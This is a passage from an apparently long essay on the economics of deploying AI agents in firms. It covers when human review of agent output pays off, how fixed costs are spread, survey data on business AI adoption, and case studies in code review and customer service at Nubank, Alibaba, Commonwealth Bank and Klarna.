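*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) turns this into advice that firms with agents should spend no more than a third of the expected harm on human review and other controls. The limit is a useful check on overspending, but it doesn't hold in every case. It applies only to spending beyond the protection the firm already has, and it assumes that each extra dollar achieves less than the last. Some precautions have no effect until they are complete. If a $700,000 change to the payment system would prevent an entire expected loss of $800,000, and half the change would prevent none of it, the firm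 should pay for the change even though it costs 88% of the expected loss.

Fraud is another exception, because a dishonest supplier looks for whatever weakness remains. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models such an attacker and finds that a defender may reasonably spend up to the full potential loss.

Very poor systems can also be a bad investment. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) shows that in the Gordon–Loeb model the best spending can be zero when a system is already safe and also when it is very vulnerable. The second case would correspond to an agent whose k is so small that testing and rewriting barely reduce its mistakes. The firm should then drop the agent or wait for a better model.

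### When to check every invoice

So far, the $2 review has been part of the example without any justification. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who advised manufacturers on quality, had a rule for deciding whether to inspect parts before using them. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it. Checking every part costs the price of one check each time. Checking nothing costs the failure rate multiplied by the loss from a missed failure. Checking is therefore cheaper when:

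> failure rate > cost of a check / loss from a missed failure

The firm should check everything if the failure rate is above this level and nothing if it is below. Checking half the parts is never the cheapest option, because if one check is worth its cost, so is the next one.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every circuit at $0.30 each. A bad circuit cost $30 to repair later, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% were bad. The actual rate was 0.015%. With 60 circuits in each television, the company was wasting almost $18 a set. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate of one in 2,000, so the store needed to check them all.

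For the invoice agent, a $2 check and a $200 loss give a break-even rate of 1%. But Deming's rule assumes that a check finds every failure, and the accountant will miss some. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a corrected version for invoices and similar documents:

> failure rate before review > cost of a check / loss + failure rate after review

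Suppose the agent gets 3% of invoices wrong and the accountant catches two thirds of the mistakes, leaving the 1% in the example. The right-hand side is 1% + 1%, or 2%, which is below the agent's 3%, so the review pays. It costs $2 per invoice and prevents $4 of losses. If the agent improves and she still catches two thirds of its mistakes, review stops paying once the agent's failure rate drops below 1.5%.

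Her time may also be worth more than her wage. While she checks one invoice, others wait, and *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that a reviewer with a long queue should check only the riskier outputs. False alarms use up her time too. In *The More the Better?* (2026), which compares AI reviewers on financial memos, a team of agents generally caught more errors than a single agent but raised more false alarms. The team is therefore the better choice only if a missed error costs enough relative to a false alarm. When only 1% to 5% of entries contain errors, the cost ratio required is roughly 10 to 60 times the one required in the test memos.

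A bad enough check isn't worth running, however little it costs. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) simulated AI workers that voted on each case. In 10% of cases, a shared failure misled most of them. When the checker always made the same mistake in those cases, checking everything left 11.8% of the verdicts wrong, compared with 11.6% with no checking.

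### Sorting the invoices first

Deming's rule treats all items alike, but a firm often knows that some are riskier. It can then decide separately for each risk group whether to check all the items or none. In the earlier example, the agent failed on 0.5% of ordinary invoices and 5% of those with amended contracts. With a break-even rate of 1.5%, the accountant should check every invoice with an amended contract and none of the others.

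A firm can use an LLM judge to help decide which outputs need a full check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that, with a cheap and imperfect first check, the best policy has two cut-offs. The firm accepts outputs that score above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one, and pays for a full check on those in between. If the judge's scores are uninformative, many outputs need a full check and the judge saves little.

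The accountant can also vary how carefully she checks. In a model by Lijo, she searches a draft for an error, and she is less likely to find one with each extra minute. If an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, and missing one means 600 minutes lost later, checking is worthwhile when more than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. At ten times that error rate, she should spend about 11.5 minutes on each draft. If the rate rises tenfold again, she should add only another 11.5 minutes. If she believes the agent is ten times better than it is, she saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft but loses 45 more minutes later, on average.

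Lijo also tested AI reviewers on financial briefs with nine figures to check. Their instructions said that each check took three minutes and a missed error lost ten hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. The reviewers nearly always checked everything or nothing, and they switched at about that threshold. But when they were told that 3% of briefs were wrong and the true rate was 30%, they let an error through in 22.5% of briefs. Reviewers given the true rate let none through. The experiment used one model and gave it the time figures in its instructions, so it is weak evidence about accountants, but it shows how much the rule depends on an accurate failure rate.

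### When the failure rate won't stay still

Deming meant his rule for a stable process. According to SPC for Excel, even a firm that stops inspecting has to keep taking samples to notice when the failure rate changes. Emmanuel Papadakis, who worked on inspection in manufacturing, applied the rule to real cases. The aim was to improve each process until full inspection could stop, but several processes never reached that point.

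Agents are less stable than most machines. Suppose an agent gets 0.5% of invoices wrong for eleven months and 12.5% in the month after a bad update. The average is 1.5%, exactly the break-even rate, so over the year it costs the firm the same whether the accountant checks every invoice or none. With 1,000 invoices a month, checking every invoice only in the bad month would save about $14,700 compared with either policy, minus the cost of the samples that reveal the problem.

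Before she stops checking, the firm also needs evidence that the failure rate is below the break-even rate. If the break-even rate is 1.5%, this takes about 200 checked invoices without a mistake. If each mistake costs $2,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.15%, and the firm needs about 2,000 invoices without a mistake.

### Rare disasters

The $200 loss is an average, which a firm can underestimate if expensive mistakes are rare. If 99 mistakes cost $100 each and the hundredth costs $10,100, the average is $200, but a firm that looks at its last 50 mistakes will probably estimate the average at $100.

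Some disasters are too rare to appear in any record, so Casoria and colleagues calculate how often a firm could afford one. In their most favourable case, a security team that fully automated its work with an accurate model would lose money if the model caused a $10.22 million break-in more than about once every seven years.

The same calculation works for invoices. With 20,000 invoices a year and mistakes that cost $200 each, the agent saves $90,000 a year after its fixed cost. A single $5 million fraud would cancel almost 56 years of savings. The agent therefore saves money only if it allows such a fraud less than once in about 1.1 million invoices, which the manufacturer can't show by testing. The manufacturer should limit the size of payments instead, and add the cost of that limit to the fixed cost.

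A choice that makes money on average can still be a bad one. If a $5 million loss would bankrupt the manufacturer, a few thousand dollars of expected profit is too little to justify the risk.

### What a trial is worth

The failure rate is often uncertain. Casoria and colleagues varied the uncertainty in their model's inputs. When it was high, no configuration that left analysts doing most of the work was profitable with high confidence unless people could spot wrong answers immediately. Their accuracy figures come partly from obsolete AI models, so they probably underestimate the profits from current ones, but uncertainty about the inputs would still widen the range of results.

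A trial can be worth paying for when the firm is unsure of the agent's failure rate. Suppose a mistake costs $2,000, the manufacturer has 20,000 invoices a year, and the failure rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. After subtracting the fixed cost, the firm gains $110,000 in the first year if the rate is 0.5% and loses $290,000 if it is 1.5%. The average is a loss of $90,000, so without more information the firm should not use the agent. If it could learn the true rate first, it would use the agent only if the rate were 0.5%, and its expected gain would be half of $110,000, or $55,000. If the firm looks only one year ahead, that is the most it should pay for any trial.

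A real trial gives a less certain answer. Suppose the accountant checks 600 of the agent's decisions, and the firm goes ahead if she finds four mistakes or fewer. A good agent passes about 82% of the time and a bad one about 5%. The trial is then worth:

> 0.5 × 0.82 × $110,000 − 0.5 × 0.05 × $290,000 ≈ $37,000

At ten minutes an invoice and $100 an hour, the checking costs $10,000, which leaves $27,000. But the firm has to build something to test. If this takes $30,000 of the $80,000 and the firm abandons the agent 57% of the time, it wastes about $17,000 on average. The trial is still worth about $10,000, and more if a good agent would stay in use for several years.

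A firm can't know in advance which invoices it must check to choose between ways of reviewing AI work. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) studies how many verified answers the firm has to buy to make that choice. In some cases, one answer would be enough if the firm knew which to buy, but without that knowledge it may have to buy more than half of the answers on average, however it searches.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Practical Guide to Gaining Value From LLMs* recommends a pilot once a task satisfies Westerman's cost equation. Under that rule, the manufacturer in the example above would never run a pilot, because its best estimate beforehand is a loss. A pilot is most valuable when the estimate is close to break-even and could easily be wrong in either direction. It is unlikely to change the decision when an agent would clearly save or lose money.

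A firm can also gain by waiting. McKinsey points out that a task that fails the test today may pass in a few months as models improve and prices fall, and recommends regular reviews. A firm that waits loses the savings in the meantime, but it avoids paying to test a model it will soon replace. The saved invoices and written rules keep most of their value whether or not the firm waits.

### Rules that help people too

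Those written rules may be useful even if the firm never buys an agent. Suppose the accountant's notes on amendments and duplicates help her colleagues cut their failure rate from 0.5% to 0.3%. On 20,000 invoices a year, at $200 a mistake, that saves $8,000 a year. New staff may also learn the job faster. If the notes cost $20,000 of the $80,000 and the firm would have written them anyway, the savings from the agent have to cover only the other $60,000.

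The agent also saves less when staff do better work. If their error rate is 0.3%, the saving falls from $8.50 to $8.10 an invoice. A firm that compares a carefully instructed agent with staff who have never seen the rules in writing will credit the agent with improvements that the written rules alone could have produced.

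## Which firms can spread the cost?

A fixed cost of $80,000 a year comes to $16 per invoice for a firm that handles 5,000 invoices and $0.80 for one that handles 100,000. An agent that loses money at a small firm can therefore be profitable at a large one. Economists have studied this effect in most detail for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images.

### Why computer vision rarely paid for one firm

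Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how much of the visual work that AI could do was worth automating. One of their examples is a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera and a model that recognises spoiled food could save at most about $14,000 a year. In their main estimates, the engineering for a vision system costs $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year after that.

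They made the same comparison for 414 tasks across US firms of all sizes. Only 23% of the pay for these tasks went to work that a firm could have done more cheaply with AI. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

A "bare-bones" version of the estimate assumes that data and computing are free and that a small team builds the system for $165,000, plus $122,840 a year for maintenance. Under these assumptions, the share worth automating rises only to 49%. The bakery would still lose money, because maintenance alone would cost more than eight times what the system saved.

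### The price of near-perfect accuracy

The 2024 study treated each task as either automated or not. Some of the same researchers later dropped that assumption. In the model of Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a firm also chooses how accurate a system to buy, and people do the rest of the work. The cost of a task is then:

> cost = pay for the task × (1 − visual share × share of visual work saved) + cost of the AI system

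The visual share is included because a camera can do only the visual part of a task. A truck driver who inspects a vehicle also listens to the engine, for example.

Li and colleagues estimate the share of work saved by measuring how much uncertainty the AI removes. Suppose a worker must identify which of eight valves a photograph shows. Three yes-or-no questions are enough, because each one halves the possibilities. If the AI narrows the choice to two valves, one question remains, so it has saved two thirds of the work. The method relies on psychology experiments in which people took longer to choose as the uncertainty grew. It is less convincing if the worker also has to check that the right valve is one of the two.

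The closer a model gets to perfect accuracy, the more data and computing each further improvement takes. Li and colleagues trained a vision model in 80 different set-ups and fitted a curve to the results. On a task with two categories, they estimate that a small set-up saves 80.4% of the work. Using four times the data, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times as large raises this to 91.1%. On a task with 500 categories, the same expansion raises the saving from 35.1% to 75.1%.

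A firm should pay for more accuracy only while the extra labour it saves is worth more than the extra cost. If a firm spends $1 million a year on a two-category visual task, raising accuracy from 80.4% to 91.1% saves $107,000 a year. If it spends $10 million, the same improvement saves $1.07 million, so a large firm can justify a better system. Once the next improvement costs more than it saves, the cheapest choice is partial automation, in which people finish what the system can't do reliably.

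Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 tasks, using a survey of 3,778 people whom they call domain experts. The respondents came from a recruitment website, had at least two years' work experience and said they knew the occupation, so the label may overstate some respondents' expertise. The engineering costs, $2.14 million to build a system and $295,000 a year to maintain it in 2024 prices, come from a single IBM forecasting project.

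If every firm has to build its own system, only 10.8% of the pay for visual work is worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 points of this and full automation for 2.4. Over 99.99% of firms would automate nothing. The 2024 study's figure was 23%, but the newer study uses some harsher assumptions, such as that firms retrain their models six times a year instead of once. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that vision systems had become less attractive.

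### One system for many firms

The estimates are much higher when firms share a system. If one system serves a whole industry group, such as all bakeries, automation becomes worthwhile for 96.7% of visual work, measured by pay. If one system serves the entire US economy, the figure is 99.6%. Visual work is a small part of what people do, so even that share accounts for less than 4% of all US pay.

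Over five years, the engineering costs about $3.5 million after discounting, while the bakery saves about $65,000. More than 50 such bakeries would have to share the system before their savings covered the engineering. If 1,000 bakeries shared it, each would pay about $3,500 for the engineering, plus the cost of cameras, data and computing.

Sharing a system also weakens the paper's claim that partial automation is often the best choice in the long run. When one system serves the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 points, because so many users split the cost of the extra accuracy. In this model, partial automation is the best choice mostly when a system has too few users to justify full automation.

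The figures for shared systems are best read as upper limits, because they leave out the cost of finding customers and fitting the system to each one. Svanberg and colleagues had found a similar jump, to 88% with national sharing, but doubted that firms would share systems that widely soon. They cited a sales blog's figure that as few as 20% of attempts to sell IT to large companies succeed. They also expected firms to withhold sensitive data. One manufacturer they studied wanted a system to recognise its own parts in customers' photographs, and they thought an outside supplier was unlikely to have enough pictures of those parts.

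### From vision models to agents

Agents built on ready-made language models avoid much of this expense. A firm doesn't have to label thousands of images, and most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed relied on written instructions instead of training a model. Svanberg and colleagues note that language seems to carry over between settings better than vision, and that firms often already have a lot of text. Their bare-bones estimate is probably the closer comparison for an agent.

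The percentages for vision therefore can't be used as estimates for agents. Li and colleagues assume an engineering cost of over $700,000 a year, about nine times the $80,000 in the invoice example. A lower fixed cost reduces the break-even volume, so many more firms exceed it.

The reasoning carries over to agents better. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, written by two of the researchers behind the 2024 study, uses "last mile" for the work of adapting a general model to a particular use. For an agent, that work is mostly specification and testing. Near-perfect reliability is also expensive for agents, because it takes many tests to show. A firm can accept a failure rate of 1% and have the accountant check the riskier invoices, which is a form of partial automation.

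Anthropic's data on its business customers also suggest that preparation matters more than the price of the model. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that firms' use of Claude responded only weakly to price. It suggests that the bottleneck for complex work may be giving the model the right information, which can require a firm to reorganise its records at considerable cost. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the finding about price. The data also cover only firms already using Claude, so they can't show how many others the fixed cost deterred.

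### How suppliers spread the cost

A supplier can develop an agent once and sell it to many firms. If 100 clinics use Canvas Medical's agent, the $117,000 the company spent on testing comes to about $1,170 per clinic. Li and colleagues write that industry-specific agents are generally not yet available, but most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already served other companies.

A supplier can charge by the task, which turns much of the customer's fixed cost into a running cost. If it charges only for successful tasks, it also bears the cost of failed attempts. But the supplier and the customer then have to agree on what counts as a success, such as whether an agent that pays a duplicate invoice has processed it successfully.

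Suppose a supplier charges $3 per invoice, and the manufacturer still spends $15,000 a year on its own rules and tests. If labour, review and mistakes cost the same as before, the saving falls from $8.50 to $6 per invoice, but the break-even volume also falls, from about 9,400 invoices to 2,500. Building its own agent is cheaper for the manufacturer only above 26,000 invoices a year.

A contract minimum can cancel much of this benefit. If the supplier requires at least $30,000 a year, the manufacturer needs 5,000 invoices to break even instead of 2,500. A small firm should therefore check the minimum before comparing prices per invoice.

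Suppliers can also share tests among their customers. Almost every firm that buys an invoice agent needs to know how the agent handles duplicates, foreign currencies and requests to change bank details. The supplier can write tests for these cases once and rerun them whenever the model changes. If one customer reports a new kind of failure, the supplier can add a test that protects all the others.

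When a standard product doesn't fit the work, some suppliers send a forward-deployed engineer. This cost is much harder to spread because the engineer works for one customer at a time. The Oracle project took four months. If those months cost the invoice supplier $80,000 and it earns $2.50 on each invoice after running costs, the customer has to send it 32,000 invoices before it recovers the cost of the engineer. The supplier can accept a smaller customer if the engineer's work will be useful to other customers, or it can charge for the engineer separately.

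Sharing the cost helps customers only if the supplier passes the savings on. Brookings warns that the advantage of size could leave some markets with a single provider. A manufacturer with 100,000 invoices could then threaten to build its own agent, but the only alternative for one with 5,000 would be to have its accountant do the work.

### What each firm still has to supply

A supplier can't know the manufacturer's own rules, such as its allowance for extra castings. The manufacturer has to write these itself and test whether the agent follows them. It may also be unable to share the tests, because they contain its contract prices and its competitors may use the same supplier.

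The supplier's failure rate may not apply to the manufacturer either. Suppose only 2% of the supplier's test invoices have amended contracts, compared with 40% of the manufacturer's invoices. The agent in the earlier example would then fail about 0.6% of the supplier's tests but 2.3% of the manufacturer's invoices. The manufacturer should ask for results by type of invoice and then test the agent on a sample of its own invoices.

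Firms also differ in how much error they can tolerate, because a mistake costs some far more than others. A supplier that tests to a single standard will choose one that satisfies most of its customers, and the rest have to pay for more testing or add their own reviews.

### Which firms use AI

Official US figures show that AI use rises with the size of the firm. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charts the results that the bureau published on 22 October 2026, averaged over six rounds of its business survey:

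| Employees | Firms that had used AI in the past two weeks |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |

Smaller firms are further behind in using AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), fewer than 20% of firms with up to four employees used AI in May 2026. Between December and May, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

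These figures cover AI of every kind, so a shop whose owner drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a bank with hundreds of agents. They also can't be compared with figures from before November 2025, when the bureau changed its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in "any business function". *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of the businesses the bureau contacted over the following months replied.

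Other surveys find much higher use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. Its figures appear to come from Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses and whose customers may be keener on new technology than most. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in the mix of firms surveyed. The Census Bureau gives a two-person plumbing firm the same weight as a bank, and small firms far outnumber large ones. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by their number of employees, the share using AI rose from 18% to 32%.

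### Why large firms go first

Fixed costs that keep small firms out could explain the pattern by size, but the pattern would probably appear even without them. Suppose every department has a 5% chance of using AI, whatever firm it belongs to. A firm with one department then has a 5% chance of using AI somewhere, and a firm with ten has about a 40% chance. The survey would show large firms far ahead even though their departments were no more likely to use AI than those in small firms.

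Large firms are also more likely to have the technology that AI depends on. *A.I. Adoption in America Who What and Where* (2024), which uses data from before the current generation of agents, found that firms with AI relied more on digital records and cloud computing. AI use also varies by industry. In May 2026, about 40% of firms in the information sector used it, compared with 14% in retail.

The tasks firms use AI for give slightly better evidence about fixed costs. In the Census data, 52% of firms that use AI use it in sales and marketing, the most common business function. Production, distribution and sourcing are among the least common. Among firms whose employees use generative AI, 85% report using it for writing or editing. An employee can start using a chatbot for such work in an afternoon, whereas an agent that orders supplies needs rules, permissions and tests. This pattern fits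 the idea that fixed costs hold back the more demanding uses, but firms may also avoid those uses because mistakes there cost more.

A better test would compare firms of different sizes that are in the same industry, have similar records and do the same task. If fixed cost is the obstacle, the gap between large and small firms should be wide for agents that each firm has to specify and narrow for products that work on the first day. None of these surveys separates agents from other AI in enough detail to check this.

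### When being small helps

A small firm may have a much lower fixed cost than a large one. Its processes have fewer exceptions, and the owner often knows all of them. She can settle a disputed rule on the spot, without holding a workshop for experts or consulting a finance director. The firm may also have only one or two computer systems to connect.

PYMNTS's *Small Businesses Find Their Next Hire May Be an AI Agent* (2026) opens with Mónica Taher, co-owner of a cleaning company, who used to lose hours every week deciding which crew should go where. Suppose an owner like her spends five hours a week on the schedule and values her time at $40 an hour. If an agent drafts the schedule and she corrects it in an hour and a half, she saves 175 hours, or $7,000, over a 50-week year. If she also spends 40 hours explaining her rules and testing the agent, spends ten more updating the rules during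 the year, and pays $600 for the software, she ends the year $4,400 better off.

She can manage with so little testing because she sees every schedule before it goes out, and a mistake she misses can usually be fixed with a phone call. Small firms seem to choose work of this kind. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reports a survey of 2,474 owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these, 64% used AI to write marketing material and 15% to write or fix software. These owners are probably more ambitious than average.

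Having less to reorganize around an agent may matter as much as size. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that industrial AI reduced US manufacturers' productivity and profits in the short run, mostly at older businesses. Their data are from 2017 and 2021 and don't cover language models. Still, a young firm with few established routines has less to change when it adopts an agent, and Yotzov and colleagues also found higher AI use among younger firms.

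A small firm still needs as many tests as a large one. For a firm with 1,000 invoices a year, the 299 tests needed to show a failure rate below 1% would cost about $5,000 at the earlier rates. Checking every invoice would cost $2,000, so the firm should do that instead. But if the owner is the only expert, nobody else can catch her mistakes, and a single large loss could close the business. She therefore needs strict payment limits even if she skips the formal tests.

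A firm with 5,000 invoices would save $42,500 a year with its own agent, about half of the $80,000 fixed cost. The supplier's product at $3 an invoice would leave it $15,000 better off, but with the $30,000 minimum contract it would gain nothing.

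## Which tasks justify the cost?

A firm that can't justify an agent for its 5,000 invoices may still justify one for other work. An agent is easier to justify when a task comes up often, which spreads the fixed cost, and when its rules rarely change, since every change adds to that cost. The saving on each task is larger when results are quick to check, mistakes are inexpensive, and errors show up soon.

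The entries below are rough judgements about a typical firm, and a particular firm may differ a lot.

| Task | Yearly volume | Loss per failure | Cost of checking a result | Delay before errors show | How often the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | High | Usually small | Minutes | Days to months | When contracts change |
| Changing software | High | Usually small, sometimes an outage | Low where good tests exist | Seconds to years | With most new features |
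| Customer service | Very high | Usually small, sometimes a large claim | Low per chat, but there are too many to read | Minutes to weeks | With each new product or policy |
| Clinical and insurance paperwork | High | Can be serious | Minutes of an expensive expert's time | Days to months | When insurers or regulators revise them |
| Financial models | Low | Can be enormous | Hours | Months to years | Partly new for each deal |
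| Legal drafting | Low to moderate | Can be enormous | Hours | Often years | With new laws and each new client |
| One-off decisions | One | Varies | Often impossible in advance | Months to years | No settled rules |

### Why the model's price matters so little

The table leaves out the price of running the model, which seems to have little influence on what businesses use it for. Appel and colleagues studied businesses that connect Claude to their own software and pay by the amount of text it reads and writes. In their raw data from August 2025, businesses used Claude more for the more expensive tasks. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs made up 44% of use, even though they cost over 50% more than sales tasks.

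Programming is expensive because it takes long inputs and outputs, but businesses presumably use models for it because they do it well. Among tasks with similar characteristics, a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use, a result the researchers call preliminary. The comparison is between different tasks in the same month, so it doesn't show how use would change if the price of one task fell.

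The price in these figures covers only the model's fee, not the work of writing the specification, running the tests and reviewing the results. In the invoice example, with 20,000 invoices a year, the manufacturer pays $7.50 per invoice: $0.50 for the model, $2 for review, $1 for extra mistakes and $4 towards the fixed cost. A 10% cut in the model's price would therefore lower the total by less than 1%.

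A business could therefore be very sensitive to the total cost and still hardly react to the fee. If the fee is a fifteenth of the total, as it is here, a 0.29% response to a 1% change in the fee equals a response of more than 4% to a 1% change in the total. Anthropic's data can't show whether this is why the response was weak, but they give firms no reason to ignore the cost of specification and validation.

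### Software: cheap checks and busy reviewers

Programmers automated much of their checking long before they had agents. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run, catches many errors within seconds, and tests can catch others within minutes. An agent can run the same checks and correct its work before anyone sees it. Many firms also have a second programmer review each change before it goes live, and writing code faster does not by itself speed up that review.

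*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of doubling the number of pull requests they completed with the help of AI within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review. The company reached the target after ten months. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

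AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer before and after they began using AI, and with coworkers in the same months, they estimated a gain of about 46%. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of 14% to 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though these methods tend to understate a gain that grows with use. Developers also weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the heaviest users may have been the most productive anyway.

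The company spent $856 per developer on its main coding agent in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. If a developer costs the company $12,000 a month, the agent pays for itself once it raises useful output by about 7%. But this calculation leaves out the extra work for reviewers. Pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to read.

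The company coped mostly by having software do the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise after the company dropped some human reviews. Perhaps the reviews had rarely caught anything that would have led to a reversal, in which case the company was right to drop some of them. But the reversal rate doesn't capture flaws that make the code harder to change next year, or security holes that nobody has found. The study is therefore good evidence that quality did not drop suddenly, but weak evidence about damage that takes longer to appear.

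Other organisations show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and typically reviewed changes that did 8.1 percentage points less often. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably developers who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% before such agents existed to below 30%, so these developers already worked with less review than most.

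He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go live without a person's review. A firm might let an agent change the layout of an internal report after tests alone, but require a programmer to read any change to the code that releases payments. Firms should also expect less from agents on old systems. AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. The newer collections used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. Old code also tends to contain more undocumented rules.

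### Customer service: small savings, many times over

A bank or an online shop may answer the same question millions of times a year, and a wrong answer about a delivery date usually costs it little. Mistakes cost more when an answer commits the firm to something, as one from Air Canada's chatbot did, or when an action moves money.

Nubank, a Brazilian bank with over 100 million customers, tested five AI agents on live customers, starting with about 1% of the traffic, and published the results in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026). The best-documented agent answers customers whose bank card has not arrived. It can look up the delivery and send a new card. Compared with an earlier version that could only search help pages and pass customers to staff, it raised the share of customers who solved their problem without staff by 29 percentage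 points and customer satisfaction scores by 37 points.

The earlier version was a weak baseline, and all the researchers worked for Nubank. The card-delivery agent scored 10 points lower on satisfaction than the bank's expert staff. Three other agents scored between 1.1 and 7.1 points lower than the staff, and the one that helps customers with overdue debts scored 23.6 points lower. The true gaps may be larger, because the agents pass difficult conversations to staff, who are then scored on harder work.

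To test the card-delivery agent, three analysts judged each of 2,130 examples and explained their verdicts. At five minutes per verdict, that would take about 530 hours, or $53,000 at the $100 an hour used for Canvas Medical's clinicians. If each conversation that staff no longer have to handle saves $2, the agent saves an average of $0.58 per enquiry, and the savings cover the labelling cost after about 92,000 enquiries. Nubank presumably gets that many quickly, but a local shop never would.

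Automatic judges trained on the labels agreed with the analysts on only 73% to 89% of new examples. They were still useful for choosing between versions of the agent, because versions that failed fewer of the judges' tests tended to get higher satisfaction scores from customers.

The best evidence comparing supervised agents with people who do the work from the start comes from an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an agent and 345 to work without one. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that chats became 16.8% shorter on the standard questions that the agent could take, and customers were no more likely to contact the company again about the same problem. But customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

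The time saved came from the 35% of the agent's chats that never needed a person. These were 64.6% shorter than similar chats handled by staff, though customers rated them 0.86 points lower. When the agent couldn't solve a problem and a person took over, the chat took 19.1% longer than if a person had handled it throughout, but ratings didn't fall. When the software alerted staff only after the customer had become frustrated, the chat took 40.8% longer, the rating fell by 0.93 points, and more customers had to come back. Workers also put less effort into these chats. Supervisors who stepped in earlier on their own initiative limited these effects.

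Staff with an agent also did slightly better on the chats they handled themselves, probably because they had more attention to spare. Across all chats, the average length fell by 3.2%, or about 15 seconds. Workers dealt with about three chats at once, so the labour saved was closer to five seconds a chat. This would save about 130 hours a year for a firm with 100,000 chats and 13,000 hours for one with ten million. Only 6% of the chats were suitable for the agent in 2024. Today's models could probably take on more, but the total saving would still scale with the number of chats.

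Some firms have counted the savings too early. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because of a new voice bot. According to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the bank's staff, disputed this in *WIN*, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The bank then reversed the cuts and confirmed to Information Age that its original decision had been wrong.

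The union was a party to the dispute, so its account needs some caution, but the bank's admission doesn't depend on it. The bank reversed the job cuts, which is different from withdrawing the bot. It had misjudged the saving rather than the bot's answers. Even if a bot answers 2,000 calls a week, the bank can still need its staff if the total number of calls rises for some other reason. To measure the saving, a firm has to compare similar customers with and without the agent over the same weeks, as Nubank and Alibaba did.

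Klarna, a Swedish payments company, also had impressive early figures for its AI assistant. 字母榜's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), a Chinese-language article about companies that regret AI layoffs, reports that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month in 2024. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time staff and expected it to add $40 million to profit that year. But Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts…*, reports that Klarna's chief executive later acknowledged that the company had relied on the chatbot too heavily to cut costs, and that it began recruiting customer service staff again in 2025. The assistant may still have saved money overall, but the number of conversations it handled was a poor measure of how many people Klarna could do without.

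字母榜 also cites a survey of 600 human-resources staff by Careerminds, a career-transition company. In 54.6% of the companies, layoffs had not been worthwhile because the AI needed more human supervision than expected. Careerminds may benefit from interest in the subject, and the respondents were judging their own firms' decisions from memory. Still, supervision is the cost a firm is most likely to miss if it looks only at the model's price.

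### Paperwork that an expert already signs

A doctor's time is expensive, and a wrong dose or a missing diagnosis in a record can do serious harm, which would normally count against using an agent to draft records. But a busy clinic produces thousands of notes and forms a year, and a doctor has to read and sign many of them whoever writes the first draft, so the clinic already bears part of the cost of review. The doctor can also check a note much faster than an outsider could, because she has just seen the patient.

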